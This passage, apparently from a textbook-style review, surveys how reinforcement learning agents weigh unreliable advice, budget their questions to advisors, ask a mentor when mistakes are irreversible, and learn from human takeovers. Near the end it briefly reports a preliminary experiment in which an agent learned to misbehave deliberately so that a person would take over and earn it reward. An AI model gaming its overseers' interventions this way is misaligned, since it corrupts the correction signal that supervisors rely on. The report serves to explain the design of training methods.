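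Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that its opponent is on the left rather than the right. The advisor is equally likely to be one who answers at random or one who is correct 90 per cent of the time. If the advisor says "right", the agent's probability that the opponent is on the right rises from 0.10 to 0.21, and its probability that the advisor is random rises from 0.50 to 0.74. The agent attributes the disagreement mostly to the advisor, but it also becomes less sure that the opponent is on the left.

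If the agent had started with no information about where the opponent was, the same advice would have raised the probability of "right" from 0.50 to 0.70. Its estimate of the advisor's reliability would not have changed, because an agent can only check advice against information it already has.

#### Results in Tag

Simulated advisors made a suggestion at every step. The table shows the average reward per trial, where a trial ends when the agent catches the opponent.

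| Agent | Weak advisor (λ = 1) | Better advisor (λ = 2) | Good advisor (λ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets no advice | −10.7 | −10.7 | −10.7 |
| Follows every suggestion | −13.7 | −7.7 | −3.3 |
| Assumes that λ is 5 | −9.7 | −5.1 | −2.8 |
| Infers λ from the advice | −8.0 | −5.0 | −2.8 |

An agent that blindly follows a weak advisor does worse than one without help, but an agent that gives the same advice the right weight benefits from it. In Asmar and Kochenderfer's experiments, the agent that inferred λ did about as well as agents given the correct value.

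Assuming the wrong λ hurt performance more in RockSample, in which a rover decides which rocks to collect. In the version with free sensor readings, an agent without advice earned 21.6. With a weak advisor, the agent that inferred λ earned 23.6, while the one that assumed λ = 5 earned 15.0.

Asmar and Kochenderfer also tried an advisor that fits none of the method's types. It gave a direction only when the opponent was close to certain walls and the agent was not. In trials where the agent had to ask for each suggestion, this advisor's suggestions raised the reward from about −10.8 to −7.4. So the method tolerates some mismatch between its types and the real advisor. Nobody has shown that it tolerates human mistakes, since all the advisors were programs.

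#### An advisor who changes

Because people tire and a new operator may take over, Asmar and Kochenderfer have the agent assume that at each step the advisor may switch, with a small probability (0.05 in the experiments), to any of the other types with equal likelihood. Without new evidence, the agent's belief slowly returns to giving every type the same probability. In the example with two types, a belief of 0.79 that the advisor is random would fall to 0.76 after one step without advice.

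When the advisor's quality dropped partway through a series of trials, the agent that assumed the advisor's type could change recovered quickly. An agent that assumed a fixed type took much longer, because it needed enough bad advice to outweigh all the good advice it had already received. However, assuming that the type can change also makes an agent forget what it has learned about the advisor. If the assumed probability of a change is 0.05, an agent that gets no advice loses most of this knowledge within about 33 steps, roughly the length of one trial. A smaller probability would slow the forgetting, and so would a model that ties changes to recognisable events, such as a change of shift.

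#### Asking at a price

In a second set of tests, the advisor spoke only when asked. Asking became one of the actions the agent could choose, so the planning algorithm weighed it against moving. In Tag, a question takes one step, during which the opponent keeps moving. Here the advisor was completely random:

| Agent | Questions per trial | Reward per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | −10.8 |
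| Infers λ, assumes a fixed type | 0.33 | −11.3 |
| Infers λ, assumes that the type can change | 5.75 | −12.6 |
| Assumes that λ is 5 | 21.6 | −15.0 |

Each simulation had 15 trials, so the agent that assumed a fixed advisor type asked only about five questions in total before it stopped asking the advisor. The agent that assumed the type could change kept checking whether the advisor had improved. The agent that assumed a good advisor needed 85 steps to catch the opponent, compared with 35 for the agent that never asked.

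With a good advisor (λ = 5), the agent that inferred λ asked roughly three questions per trial and improved its reward to −7.4. With a weak one (λ = 1), it asked roughly five and ended at −11.0, slightly worse than if it had never asked. Advice that helps when asking takes no steps may not be worth requesting when each question takes one.

A high penalty for asking can also stop the agent from ever learning that its advisor is good. In RockSample, each question deducted 1 point, and the agents that inferred λ never asked anything, even when the advisor was nearly perfect. An agent that assumed λ = 5 did ask this advisor and scored 11.8 instead of 10.2. Asmar and Kochenderfer describe not asking as rational given the agents' initial beliefs about the advisor, but an agent that never asks gets no evidence to correct those beliefs. A designer could remove the penalty for the first few questions,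 or start the agent with a higher estimate of the advisor's reliability.

#### Why a learning agent can't simply copy this

The update judges advice by Q-values that the planning algorithm has computed from a correct model, but a learning agent has only estimates of them. In the small maze, these estimates all start at 0. Until they change, the update treats all four directions as equally likely suggestions from every type of advisor, so the agent can't use the advice to work out which type it has. Later, if the estimates rank the actions wrongly, the update treats good advice as evidence of a bad advisor. The method suits tasks with a reliable model, or a learning agent whose estimates have passed an independent test.

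### Trust that differs from state to state

A single λ for the whole task also can't describe a person who is wrong about only part of it. *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Scherf, Turan and Koert, 2022) presents LUNAA, an algorithm designed for this case that works with ordinary Q-learning and needs no model.

LUNAA calculates a trust value between 0 and 1 for each piece of advice in each state, from three indicators:

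1. Consistency compares the advice with up to ten earlier suggestions for the same state. If 8 of 10 suggestions were "right", the consistency of "right" is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. Advice that makes up half of the suggestions or fewer gets 0.
2. Retrospective optimality takes the best total reward of any attempt in which the agent got this advice in this state, and places it on a scale from the lowest to the highest such value for any advice.
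3. Behavioural cues estimate how sure the person was, from how long they took to answer and how much their face moved.

Trust is the lowest of the three values, so a single low value is enough to reduce trust. The agent rejects the advice with a probability equal to 1 minus the trust or its confidence in its own policy, whichever is higher. That confidence rises on a fixed schedule.

In a small simulated grid, the advisor was right everywhere except in one state. When the wrong advice in that state varied, the first two indicators let the agent learn faster than an agent without advice or one that used only the schedule. When the advisor repeated the same wrong advice, the indicators didn't help, and the agent learned more slowly than one without advice. Repeated advice looks consistent, and its reward looks acceptable until the agent has found something better. Simulated behavioural cues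 solved the problem, but Scherf and colleagues had set them to identify uncertainty correctly 95 per cent of the time.

#### Confident mistakes

Scherf and colleagues then had 28 people advise a robot arm that sorted objects into boxes. In the first task, the objects and boxes were blue or orange, but the correct box depended on weight, which the participants couldn't see. As intended, many people advised sorting by colour. Their advice was often wrong about which box to use but much more reliable about the other steps, such as when to grasp an object. The researchers used the recorded advice to train simulated learners, which learned faster with the first two indicators than with the schedule alone.

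Response times helped only when people knew they were unsure. In another task, participants knew that weight mattered and took a median of 2.56 seconds to choose a box for an unfamiliar object, compared with 1.27 seconds for advice about other steps. But in the colour task, people who got no feedback on the results chose wrongly, and they chose a box slightly faster than they gave other advice (1.60 seconds compared with 1.81). Facial movement did not clearly separate certain from uncertain advice.

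An agent has reason to doubt advice that a person gives slowly, but it shouldn't trust advice just because it came quickly, since people can be confidently and consistently wrong. The agent has to rely on reward to detect those mistakes, so it must try actions the person didn't suggest.

### Combining several sources of advice

A second advisor could expose the first one's mistakes, but the agent then needs a way to combine suggestions that may conflict. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Bayesian Fusion of Multimodal Advice* (Trick, Herbert and colleagues, 2022) studies a related problem, in which one person gives advice by speech and gesture and the robot may misunderstand either. The same Bayesian fusion applies to advice from several people.

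For each channel, a classifier gives every action a probability of being what the person meant. The program multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose a robot has to fetch flour, and a flower is next to it on the shelf. The gesture classifier gives the flower 0.50, the flour 0.45 and everything else 0.05. The speech classifier gives the flour 0.40, the flower 0.25 and everything else 0.35. If "everything else" is a single action, the flour gets 0.56 and the flower 0.39.

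Trick and colleagues compared their method with an older one from *Multi-modal Feedback for Affordance-driven Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Cruz, Parisi and Wermter, 2018), which would choose the flower in this case. The older method takes only the most likely action from each channel and, when the two differ, follows the more certain channel. This ignores that the gesture classifier gave the flour almost as high a probability. Trick and colleagues' program also picks its action at random according to the combined probabilities, so it can choose the second most likely action too.

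In a simulated grwhere one of two channels always confused left with right and up with down, an agent using the older method learned no faster than one without advice, while multiplication still helped. Ten people then taught a robot arm to fetch and pour ingredients for pancake batter. With six of them, the arm learned faster using multiplication than using the older method. The choice of method made little difference with the other four, for whom one channel had clearly recognised what they meant.

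Multiplying probabilities is correct only if the sources make their mistakes independently. Suppose two advisors each pick the correct direction from four options 80 per cent of the time, with their errors spread evenly over the other three, and both say "up". If they decided independently, the probability that "up" is right is 0.98. If the second advisor just repeats the first, it is still 0.80. The program can't tell which case applies from one answer per advisor. Trick and colleagues left handling related errors to future work.

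### When advisors agree and are wrong

Advisors also make the same mistakes when they learned the task under conditions that no longer hold. Mesto and Cruz (2026) tested this in *The Consensus Paradox*, with four expert teachers advising an agent in a grid world whose goal moved during training. Combining the teachers' suggestions by a vote that gave more weight to more confident teachers produced the highest agreement among them and the worst performance. The agent succeeded in 32.3 per cent of attempts with this method, compared with 34.5 per cent when it picked a teacher at random.

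Suppose, for example, that three teachers learned the task with the goal near the top of the grid, and a fourth learned it with the goal at the bottom, where it is now. Three teachers confidently say "up" and one says "down", so a vote is wrong every time, while a random choice is right a quarter of the time. A teacher's confidence reflects its past success and doesn't fall when the goal moves.

Mesto and Cruz conclude that disagreement can be a useful sign that the task has changed. In their results, voting and random choice differed by only 2.2 percentage points, and the correlation between disagreement and performance was 0.277, so disagreement accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in performance. These results support using disagreement as a reason to check whether the advice is still current, but not as a way to tell which teacher is right.

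*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports a similar effect without any advisors. A robot policy received several rewordings of the same instruction, and the program chose the action closest to all the policy's answers. This lowered a weaker policy's success rate on one set of tasks by 16.8 percentage points, to 68.8 per cent, but made almost no difference for a stronger policy on the same tasks. The answers all came from one policy, so their agreement was not independent evidence that the action was right.

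The same caution applies to repeated advice from one advisor. In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, Liang and Cruz (2026) had agents reuse stored advice only if the suggestions for similar situations agreed well enough. Their method was still sensitive to an advisor who was wrong 10 per cent of the time, and they noted that it does not assess the quality of the advice.

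#### Choosing one advisor

The agent can look for the one advisor who suits the current task instead of combining advice. An earlier study with simulated teachers, *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (Mesto and Cruz, 2025), had the agent consult the teacher trained for the goal nearest to the current one. When the goal kept moving, this improved performance by 159 per cent over Q-learning without advice. It worked only if the teachers were available at least 60 per cent of the time and right at least 60 per cent of the time. The accuracy threshold may be lower for human advisors, because the simulated teachers' wrong answers were always the worst possible action. The agent also had to know where the goal was, but the goal's location is often what has changed without the agent noticing.

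In a second experiment, the goal stayed in one place, and the agent chose the teacher whose advice had brought the highest total reward so far. It picked the same teacher 93 per cent of the time, one trained with the smallest reward for reaching the goal. Mesto and Cruz interpret this as a preference for cautious, consistent teachers, but the selection rule may be a simpler explanation. If the first teacher the agent tries leads it to the goal, that teacher's total moves ahead while the others stay at 0, and each further success widens the lead. It would be fairer to compare the teachers' average reward per consultation and have the agent occasionally try the others.

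### Choosing a rule

| Rule | What it needs to know | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the values of the two actions | Q-values from a network that is separate from the policy | The critic is untrained, or it underrates good advice that the agent then never tries |
| Learn a confidence for each source | The reward that follows each source's actions, in every part of the task | Rewards are rare, or the agent stops trying one source too early |
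| Move the action towards the advice | How uncertain the policy is, and a fixed precision for the person | Actions are separate choices instead of quantities, or the person's precision is badly set |
| Infer the advisor's type | A model of the task, correct Q-values and a list of possible types | The Q-values are wrong, the person fits none of the types, or questions cost too much for the agent to ask the first one |
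| Calculate trust for each state | Repeated advice in the same state and the rewards that followed | The person makes the same mistake every time and is sure of it |
| Multiply the probabilities from several sources | A realistic probability for every action from each source | The sources share their mistakes |
| Let advisors vote | Only their suggestions, and their confidence if votes are weighted | Most of the advisors learned the task before it changed |
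| Consult the advisor with the best record | Rewards for each advisor, adjusted for how often the agent asked | An early success keeps the agent from trying the others, or the task changes |

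## Deciding when to ask under a limited budget

Asmar and Kochenderfer made the agent lose time or points for each question. A simpler way to protect the advisor from too many questions is a query budget, which lets the agent ask at most B times during training. With a budget of 1,000 in a run of 100,000 steps, the agent can ask at only one step in a hundred, so it needs a rule for choosing the states in which to ask.

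How much the advisor has to watch depends on who applies this rule. In an advisor-initiated scheme, the advisor decides when to give advice and has to watch every step until the budget runs out. In an agent-initiated scheme, the agent monitors itself, and the advisor only has to be available. In a joint scheme, the agent calls the advisor, who looks at the situation and decides whether it is worth a piece of advice. The budget normally counts advice given, so an advisor who looks and stays silent uses none of it, although looking also takes attention.

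### Four rules for spending the budget

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, compared four rules for an advisor who watches all the time:

1. Early advising gives advice in the first B states, when the learner knows least.
2. Importance advising saves the advice for states where the choice of action makes a large difference.
3. Mistake correcting has the learner announce its next action. The advisor speaks only if the state is important and the action is wrong.
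4. Predictive advising works in the same way, but the advisor predicts the learner's action from its behaviour in the previous attempt, so the learner doesn't have to announce anything.

The importance of a state is the gap between the best and the worst Q-value in it:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The Q-values come from an advisor program that has already mastered the task. If all actions lead to the same reward, the gap between their Q-values is 0 and advice would be wasted.

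Suppose the advisor knows the correct Q-values for the small maze, with a discount factor of 0.9. In the top right corner, moving left into the exit is worth 10. The worst move, down, is worth 8.1 because the agent then reaches the exit two moves later. The last column of the table shows the average number of moves one hint saves on the first trip to the exit if the agent otherwise moves at random.

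| Square | Best Q-value | Worst Q-value | Importance | Moves saved by one hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.9 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Junction | 5.9 | 4.8 | 1.1 | 39 |
| Top right corner | 10.0 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 59 |

With a threshold of 1, the advisor would give hints at the junction and in the corner but not at the start. The three squares rank in the same order by importance as by savings. A single hint helps most in the corner, because an agent that misses the exit there may drift a long way back. Hints at the junction can use more of the budget, because an agent given a hint on every visit passes it about six times before it first leaves the maze.

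However, importance doesn't measure how hard a state is to reach. An advisor who saves a single hint for the corner has to wait about 280 moves for the agent to get there. If each attempt ended after 50 moves, the hint would usually go unused. A human advisor also has no table of Q-values, so they would have to judge importance by eye.

### Tests with program advisors

Torrey and Taylor used programs as both advisors and learners. In a full-sized Pac-Man maze with four ghosts, the advisor could give advice 1,000 times, which is about half the number of steps in one well-played game. Learners that used 16 simple features levelled off at about 2,600 points, while those that used seven features that were designed more carefully reached about 3,800.

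When the advisor and learner used the same features and learning algorithm, importance advising sped up learning slightly more than early advising, and mistake correcting beat both. Predictive advising matched mistake correcting for the 16-feature learners and came second for the others. Early advising helped the 16-feature learners a great deal but made no significant difference to the 7-feature learners, which had a more complicated policy to learn and gained more from advice spread over a longer period. For the 7-feature learners, the best importance rule spread its advice over 20 games, and the best mistake-correcting rule over 100.

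A weak advisor could still help a learner with more potential. When a 16-feature advisor taught a 7-feature learner, mistake correcting and predictive advising sped up learning, and the learner later outperformed its advisor. Early and importance advising had no significant effect in this pairing.

In Mountain Car, with 100 pieces of advice, the rules differed less. Predictive advising lost most of its advantage because the advisor predicted the learner's next action correctly only about half the time, compared with roughly 80 to 85 per cent in most of the Pac-Man tests.

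Two choices in these experiments matter to anyone copying the rules. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each advisor and reported the best, which favours importance advising over early advising because early advising has no threshold to tune. They also started the learners with low Q-values. An agent that starts with high Q-values assigns higher values to actions it has not tried, so it tries those before repeating the action the advisor has just recommended.

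An advisor program can also learn its own rule for when to give advice. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* treats advising as a second reinforcement learning task, and the advisor's state includes how many pieces of advice it has left. The advisor has to practise on many learners first, which few human advisors would agree to do.

### Sparing the advisor's attention

In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016) argued that people can't watch an agent constantly, and that having to would defeat the purpose of automating the task. They tested agent-initiated and joint schemes in the same Pac-Man game, again with a program as the advisor. The learners had already played 100 games alone.

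Mistake correcting produced the best learners, which scored an average of 3,056 points after 200 games of training with the advisor, compared with 2,688 under the next best rule. But the advisor had to look at 72,382 states before the budget ran out, while under the agent-initiated rules it looked at no more than 6,359.

In the most successful joint scheme, the agent called the advisor when the gap between its own best and worst Q-values was above 50. The advisor then corrected the agent only if the gap in the advisor's values was above 200 and the intended action was wrong. Once it had given advice, it kept watching until the agent no longer needed correcting. The learners did as well as with mistake correcting, and the advisor looked at 64,711 states, about 11 per cent fewer. However, it took 140 games to spend the budget instead of 90. (Amir and colleagues also give the second figure as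 50, which appears to be the difference between the two.)

The saving was small because a beginner's Q-values are poor indicators of which states are important, and the agent called the advisor at about half of all steps. When the learners had already played 300 games alone, the joint scheme saved 92,163 looks instead of 7,671 and took only 10 games longer than mistake correcting. The scheme therefore suits an agent that already plays fairly well.

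Amir and colleagues found that calling the advisor when the agent was unsure worked worse than calling at random. They treated the agent as unsure when the gap between its Q-values was small. In Pac-Man, a small gap often means that no available move is dangerous, so the advisor found nothing important and stayed silent. The researchers expected uncertainty to be more useful in tasks where the agent can undo its mistakes, such as mapping unknown territory.

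Unfamiliarity was a better signal for when to ask if the agent had a gap in its experience. In one test, agents had practised without the power pellets that let Pac-Man eat ghosts. In the full game, they never learned to use the pellets without advice, but improved quickly with it. Asking for advice in unfamiliar states worked relatively well because the states near a power pellet were both new and important.

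### Asking when several estimates disagree

A small gap between Q-values can mean that the actions are about equally good or that the agent has not yet learned which is better. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, distinguished these cases by giving one network several output layers, called heads, that each estimate every Q-value. The heads start with different random weights. As the agent gains experience, their estimates should move towards the true value and therefore towards each other. The agent asks for advice when the estimates are still far apart.

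The agent measures its uncertainty by taking the variance of the heads' estimates for each action and averaging over the actions. Suppose five heads give "right" values of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and give "up" values of 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6. The variances are 4 and 0.4, so the uncertainty is 2.2. The agent compares this with a fixed threshold, which again has to suit the size of the rewards.

The spread of the heads' estimates avoids one fault of the arbiter's loss, which stays high when an action's reward is partly random. The estimates can all settle near the average reward, and the agent then stops asking. The spread can still trigger needless questions. If one head values "right" and "up" at 9 and 8 and another values them at 2 and 1, the spread is large even though "right" has the higher value in both.

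Da Silva and colleagues tested the method with five heads and with programs as advisors. In a small grid with holes, the agent could receive up to 700 steps of advice. With their method, it learned as well as with importance advising but used only part of this budget, while importance advising used all of it. In the video game Pong, the method did better than importance advising with less advice. The Pong result comes from 20 training runs, and the graphs show only 60 per cent confidence intervals, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

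### When the network is confident and wrong

At the beginning of training, the spread between the heads reflects their random starting weights more than what the agent has learned. If the heads start far apart, every state looks uncertain, so the agent asks at each step and wastes the budget on the first states it visits, including corridors where it is unlikely to make a mistake. If the heads start close together, the agent looks confident before it has learned anything and doesn't ask at all.

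As with the arbiter's loss, a long run without reward makes the second problem worse. Suppose each head starts by giving every action in the small maze the same value, and this value differs between heads. Until the agent finds the exit, the target for each estimate is 0.9 times the head's current value. A round of updates that moves every estimate to its target therefore multiplies the variance between heads by 0.81. After 20 rounds, less than 2 per cent of the original variance is left, so the agent stops asking although it has never seen the exit.

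The heads can also make the same mistake, because they share lower layers and learn from the same memory. Da Silva and colleagues suggest training each head on a different random part of every batch, which reduces this effect. In a master's thesis, Nuttall (2022) noted that researchers usually measure uncertainty by the spread among several models and have seldom checked whether alternatives work better. Nuttall compared that approach with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and measures how much the output changes, and with networks that estimate their own variance.

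### Asking about what is new

An agent can also ask for advice in states it has not seen before. If the states are stored in a table, it only has to count its visits to each one. For images, *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) replaced the count with random network distillation, which uses two networks that start with random weights. One stays fixed, and the other learns to reproduce its output for each state that the agent trains on. The error is large for unfamiliar states and shrinks as they become familiar.

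Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, pointed out that novelty and uncertainty both fall as the agent trains, whether or not an advisor has helped it. If the advisor arrives late, the agent may already have settled on a poor policy, and it then treats every state as familiar and never asks for advice.

They fix this by updating the second network only when the agent receives advice. The remaining error then measures how new the advice would be, and a state counts as novel until the advisor has commented on it or a similar one. The agent asks with a probability equal to the error divided by a threshold. If the threshold is 0.001 and the error is 0.0004, it asks 40 per cent of the time.

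Ilhan and colleagues tested this in a nine-by-nine grid with pits, where each attempt lasted at most 50 steps and only the goal gave a reward. The advisor was a program that knew the shortest path. When it joined after 25,000 of 100,000 training steps, the agents that used uncertainty or the novelty of the state to decide when to ask failed to learn from its advice. The agent that used the novelty of the advice learned the task, even though it too had settled on a poor policy before the advisor joined.

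Asking at random moments failed in this grid even when the advisor was available from the start and the budget was 5,000. In the small maze, hints at half of all steps were enough for the agent to get out quickly. In this grid, the agent could step into a pit or run out of time between hints, so it needed advice on many steps in a row to reach the goal.

#### Too many questions

A larger budget can hurt performance. When Ilhan and colleagues raised it to 50,000, half of all training steps, early advising's performance collapsed. The agent followed the advisor for so long that it gathered too little experience of its own policy, much like Ostrovski and colleagues' passive network.

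They then compared the rules on small versions of five Atari games, with a training run of 1.5 million steps and trained agents as advisors. The table shows how much each rule's final score differed, on average, from that of early advising with the same budget.

| When the agent asks | Budget of 50,000 | Budget of 250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −35.0% | −33.0% |
| At random moments | +5.6% | +15.9% |
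| When its value estimates are uncertain | +9.7% | +12.1% |
| When the state is new | +17.0% | +10.8% |
| When the advice would be new | +20.3% | +17.1% |

With the larger budget, asking at random did almost as well as the best rule, because it left the agent many steps to act on its own. These results are averages, and the games differed widely. In Breakout, asking for new advice beat early advising by 62.5 per cent with the smaller budget, while in Space Invaders even the agent without advice finished only 2.3 per cent behind early advising. Ilhan and colleagues had tuned the thresholds of the three more elaborate rules for each game at the smaller budget, so a designer who can't do this tuning can expect smaller gains.

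Early advising is still a reasonable first choice when the budget is small. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that good early experience containing rewards gives a deep network steadier targets to learn from. Early advising also needs no threshold or measure of uncertainty, but the agent has to stop asking soon enough to practise alone.

### Asking about the least decided state

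The budgets discussed so far run to hundreds or thousands of questions. Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, allowed only three to five. With so few questions, the agent waits until it has finished a round of training, plays a few test games, and then picks the state in which its policy was most uncertain. If it decided whether to ask as it reached each state, it might use up a question before reaching a state where its policy was more uncertain.

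The measure is the entropy of the policy:

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over all actions. With logarithms to base 2, an agent that gives four actions a probability of 0.25 each has an entropy of 2 bits. If one action has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. High entropy, like the small gap in Amir and colleagues' test, can mean that the agent hasn't learned which action is best or that several actions are equally good.

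The agent describes each state by objects and relations, such as "left of the ladder". The advisor names the preferred actions and can add the condition under which they are right, so that the agent can store the answer and use it in other states. Golivand and colleagues refer to a human expert but report no participants.

#### A rule that led to a loop

Golivand and colleagues first tried giving advice before training. They used a simplified version of the Atari game Kangaroo, with no enemies, in which a kangaroo climbs ladders to reach its young. The agent could learn this task without advice. When they added the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" by raising the Q-value of that action, the agent began climbing down so that it could climb up again. Badly balanced praise causes the same kind of loop in reward shaping. The researchers concluded that in a simple task, no advice may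 be better than a general rule.

Their own measurements support this only in part. They had GPT-5 write three reference rules and checked how many the final policy followed. The agent followed all three without advice and with the ladder rule alone, but only two when they combined the ladder rule with reward shaping. Going up a ladder is good advice in this game, so the fault lay in how the program changed the Q-values. The question-based method also raises the value of an advised action, so the comparison doesn't establish that questions are safer than rules given in advance.

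#### Five questions about blocks

Questions helped in harder tasks. In Blocks World, where the agent has to stack all the blocks into one tower, an agent that could ask five questions earned more reward and learned more steadily than one without advice. In Kangaroo with a hostile monkey, the agent followed one of four reference rules when it asked no questions, three when the answers included only the action, and all four when the answers also included the condition.

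Golivand and colleagues did not compare these agents with one that asked the same number of questions about randomly chosen states. Their results show that a handful of answers can be useful, but they don't show how much choosing states by entropy contributed. The comparison would be worth making because random timing was a strong competitor in Ilhan and colleagues' larger test.

### When a mistake can't be undone

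Between questions, all these agents learn by making mistakes. If the dead end in the small maze contained a pit that destroyed the robot, an agent that keeps trying every action, as the proof for Q-learning requires, would eventually step into it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that nearly all learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful, and that most algorithms essentially try every behaviour to see what works. It argues that a high-stakes system needs a designated supervisor whom it can ask for help.

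In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent can learn both safely and effectively if it can question a mentor and apply what it learns to similar states. The agent never gets to reset its environment, some of its errors are permanent, and the number of possible states is infinite. The proof bounds regret, the total reward that an agent loses by acting worse than a reference policy. Both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step and the share of steps with a question shrink towards zero over a long enough run. Plaut and colleagues believe this may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward while becoming self-sufficient in an unknown environment where errors can be permanent.

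Unlike a fixed budget B, the bound allows the total number of questions to keep growing. If that number grew with the square root of the number of steps, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in its first million. The share of steps with a question would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but any fixed budget would eventually run out, and the agent would meet its next unfamiliar state without help. Where mistakes are permanent, the designer has to decide in advance what the agent does then, such as stop or hand control to a person.

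The guarantee also depends on the agent's ability to tell which states are similar. If a corridor that ends in a pit looks the same as a safe one, the agent may apply the mentor's earlier answer and walk in without asking.

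## Letting the person take control and give it back

In a moving car, advice may come too late if the agent first has to ask for it or the person has to put it into words. The person can instead act as the arbiter by watching the agent, taking control when it makes a mistake, and handing control back afterwards. Researchers call this human-gated training, and each stretch of human control an intervention or takeover.

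*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) adapts an older method, DAgger, to human drivers. In DAgger, the expert keeps supplying actions, but at each step the car carries out either the expert's action or the agent's, chosen at random. Drivers steer by feeling how the car responds. If the car ignores some of their movements, the steering seems to lag and they may overcorrect, which makes their actions worse examples to learn from. In HG-DAgger, the person has full control from when they take over until they choose to give it up.

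### One drive, step by step

Kelly and colleagues' agent had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. Suppose one drive has ten steps. At step 4 the agent stays in its lane although a parked car is close ahead. At step 5 it is about to stay in its lane again, so the person takes control by turning the wheel and changes lane. The person drives until the end of step 7, then presses a button to return control, and the agent drives the last three steps.

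Methods differ in what the program stores from a takeover. HG-DAgger keeps the person's actions as examples to imitate. In *RLIF* (2023), Luo, Dong and colleagues treated the takeover as a penalty for what the agent had just done. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025), Peng, Mo and colleagues gave the person's action a high value and the agent's rejected action a low one, using PVP, a method they first presented in 2023. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues built HIL-SERL, which learns from the task's own reward and uses takeovers as additional experience.

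| Steps | HG-DAgger | RLIF | PVP | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3, agent drives | Nothing | Each step, with a reward of 0 | Each step, in the agent's memory | Each step and its task reward, in the general memory |
| 4, last step before the takeover | Nothing | The step, with a reward of −1 | As above | As above |
| 5–7, person drives | The person's actions, and how unsure the agent was at the moment of takeover | Each step, with a reward of 0 | The person's action and the agent's rejected one, in the human memory | Each step and its task reward, in both the general memory and the memory for demonstrations |
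| 8–10, agent drives | Nothing | Each step, with a reward of 0 | Each step, in the agent's memory | Each step and its task reward, in the general memory |

### What the agent learns from the takeover

At step 4 (situation A) and step 5 (situation B), the agent can stay in its lane or change lane. It chose to stay both times, but at B the person overrode it and changed lane.

#### Imitating the person

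HG-DAgger trains the policy by supervised learning, which adjusts it to match the stored human actions. A typical training rule reduces the average of

(π(s) − a_h)²

where π(s) is the policy's action and a_h is the person's. If 0 means staying, 1 means changing lane and the policy's output at B is 0.2, the error is 0.64 and training moves the output towards 1. The program stores nothing about A, so the takeover teaches the agent how to recover at B but not how to avoid getting there.

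The policy also copies the person's faults, and it can average two good solutions into a bad one. If a driver steers around an obstacle once to the left (−0.8) and once to the right (0.8), the output with the smallest squared error is 0, which is straight ahead.

Kelly and colleagues started from 10,000 human actions and added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In a short test with a real car and simulated obstacles, HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road, while DAgger had one collision and left the road once. Kelly and colleagues warned that they had too little data from the car to draw a firm conclusion.

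#### Treating the takeover as a penalty

RLIF gives the last action before a takeover a reward of −1 and every other action 0, then trains the agent by off-policy reinforcement learning. With Q-learning, a learning rate of 0.5, a discount factor of 0.9 and all values starting at 0, the new value of staying at A is

0 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = −0.5

Changing lane at A is still worth 0, so the agent tries that next time. The person doesn't have to drive well, because the agent learns from the fact that they stepped in.

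The timing of the takeover therefore has to be informative. In one test, simulated experts supervised a two-legged walking robot. The weakest expert reached only about 20 per cent of the reference score by itself. When it took over because a separate value function rated its action above the agent's, RLIF reached 103 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for HG-DAgger. When the same expert took over at random moments, RLIF reached only 19 per cent.

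#### Labelling both actions

PVP uses no reward at all. For the takeover steps, it trains the Q-values to reduce

(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²

where a_n is the agent's rejected action. At B, this moves the value of changing lane towards 1 and the value of staying towards −1. For all steps, including those the agent drove, PVP also reduces

(Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′))²

which spreads the labels to earlier situations. If changing lane at B has a value of 1, staying at A moves towards 0.9, because it led to B. RLIF lowered the value of that same action. PVP teaches the agent to follow the person's route, which includes driving up to the parked car and changing lane there, whereas RLIF teaches it to stay away from places where the person stepped in.

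Instead of using PVP's labels, a program could reward human actions with 1, but Peng and colleagues point out that it couldn't give rejected actions a reward of −1, because the car never carries them out and the program has no data on where they would have led. With only the reward of 1, the agent in a preliminary experiment learned to misbehave so that the person would take over. The rewards add up the longer this goes on, as praise does in reward shaping. PVP's labels don't add up in this way, and they mark the misbehaviour itself as bad.

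In Peng and colleagues' experiments, people supervised all of the human-in-the-loop training. In a driving simulator with keyboard control, PVP succeeded on 86 per cent of test drives after 40,000 training steps, of which people drove 14,600. HG-DAgger succeeded on under 5 per cent after 39,000 human steps, though that figure appears to come from a single run. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, PVP learned to drive a route in 16 minutes, and people drove 1,200 of the 20,000 steps.

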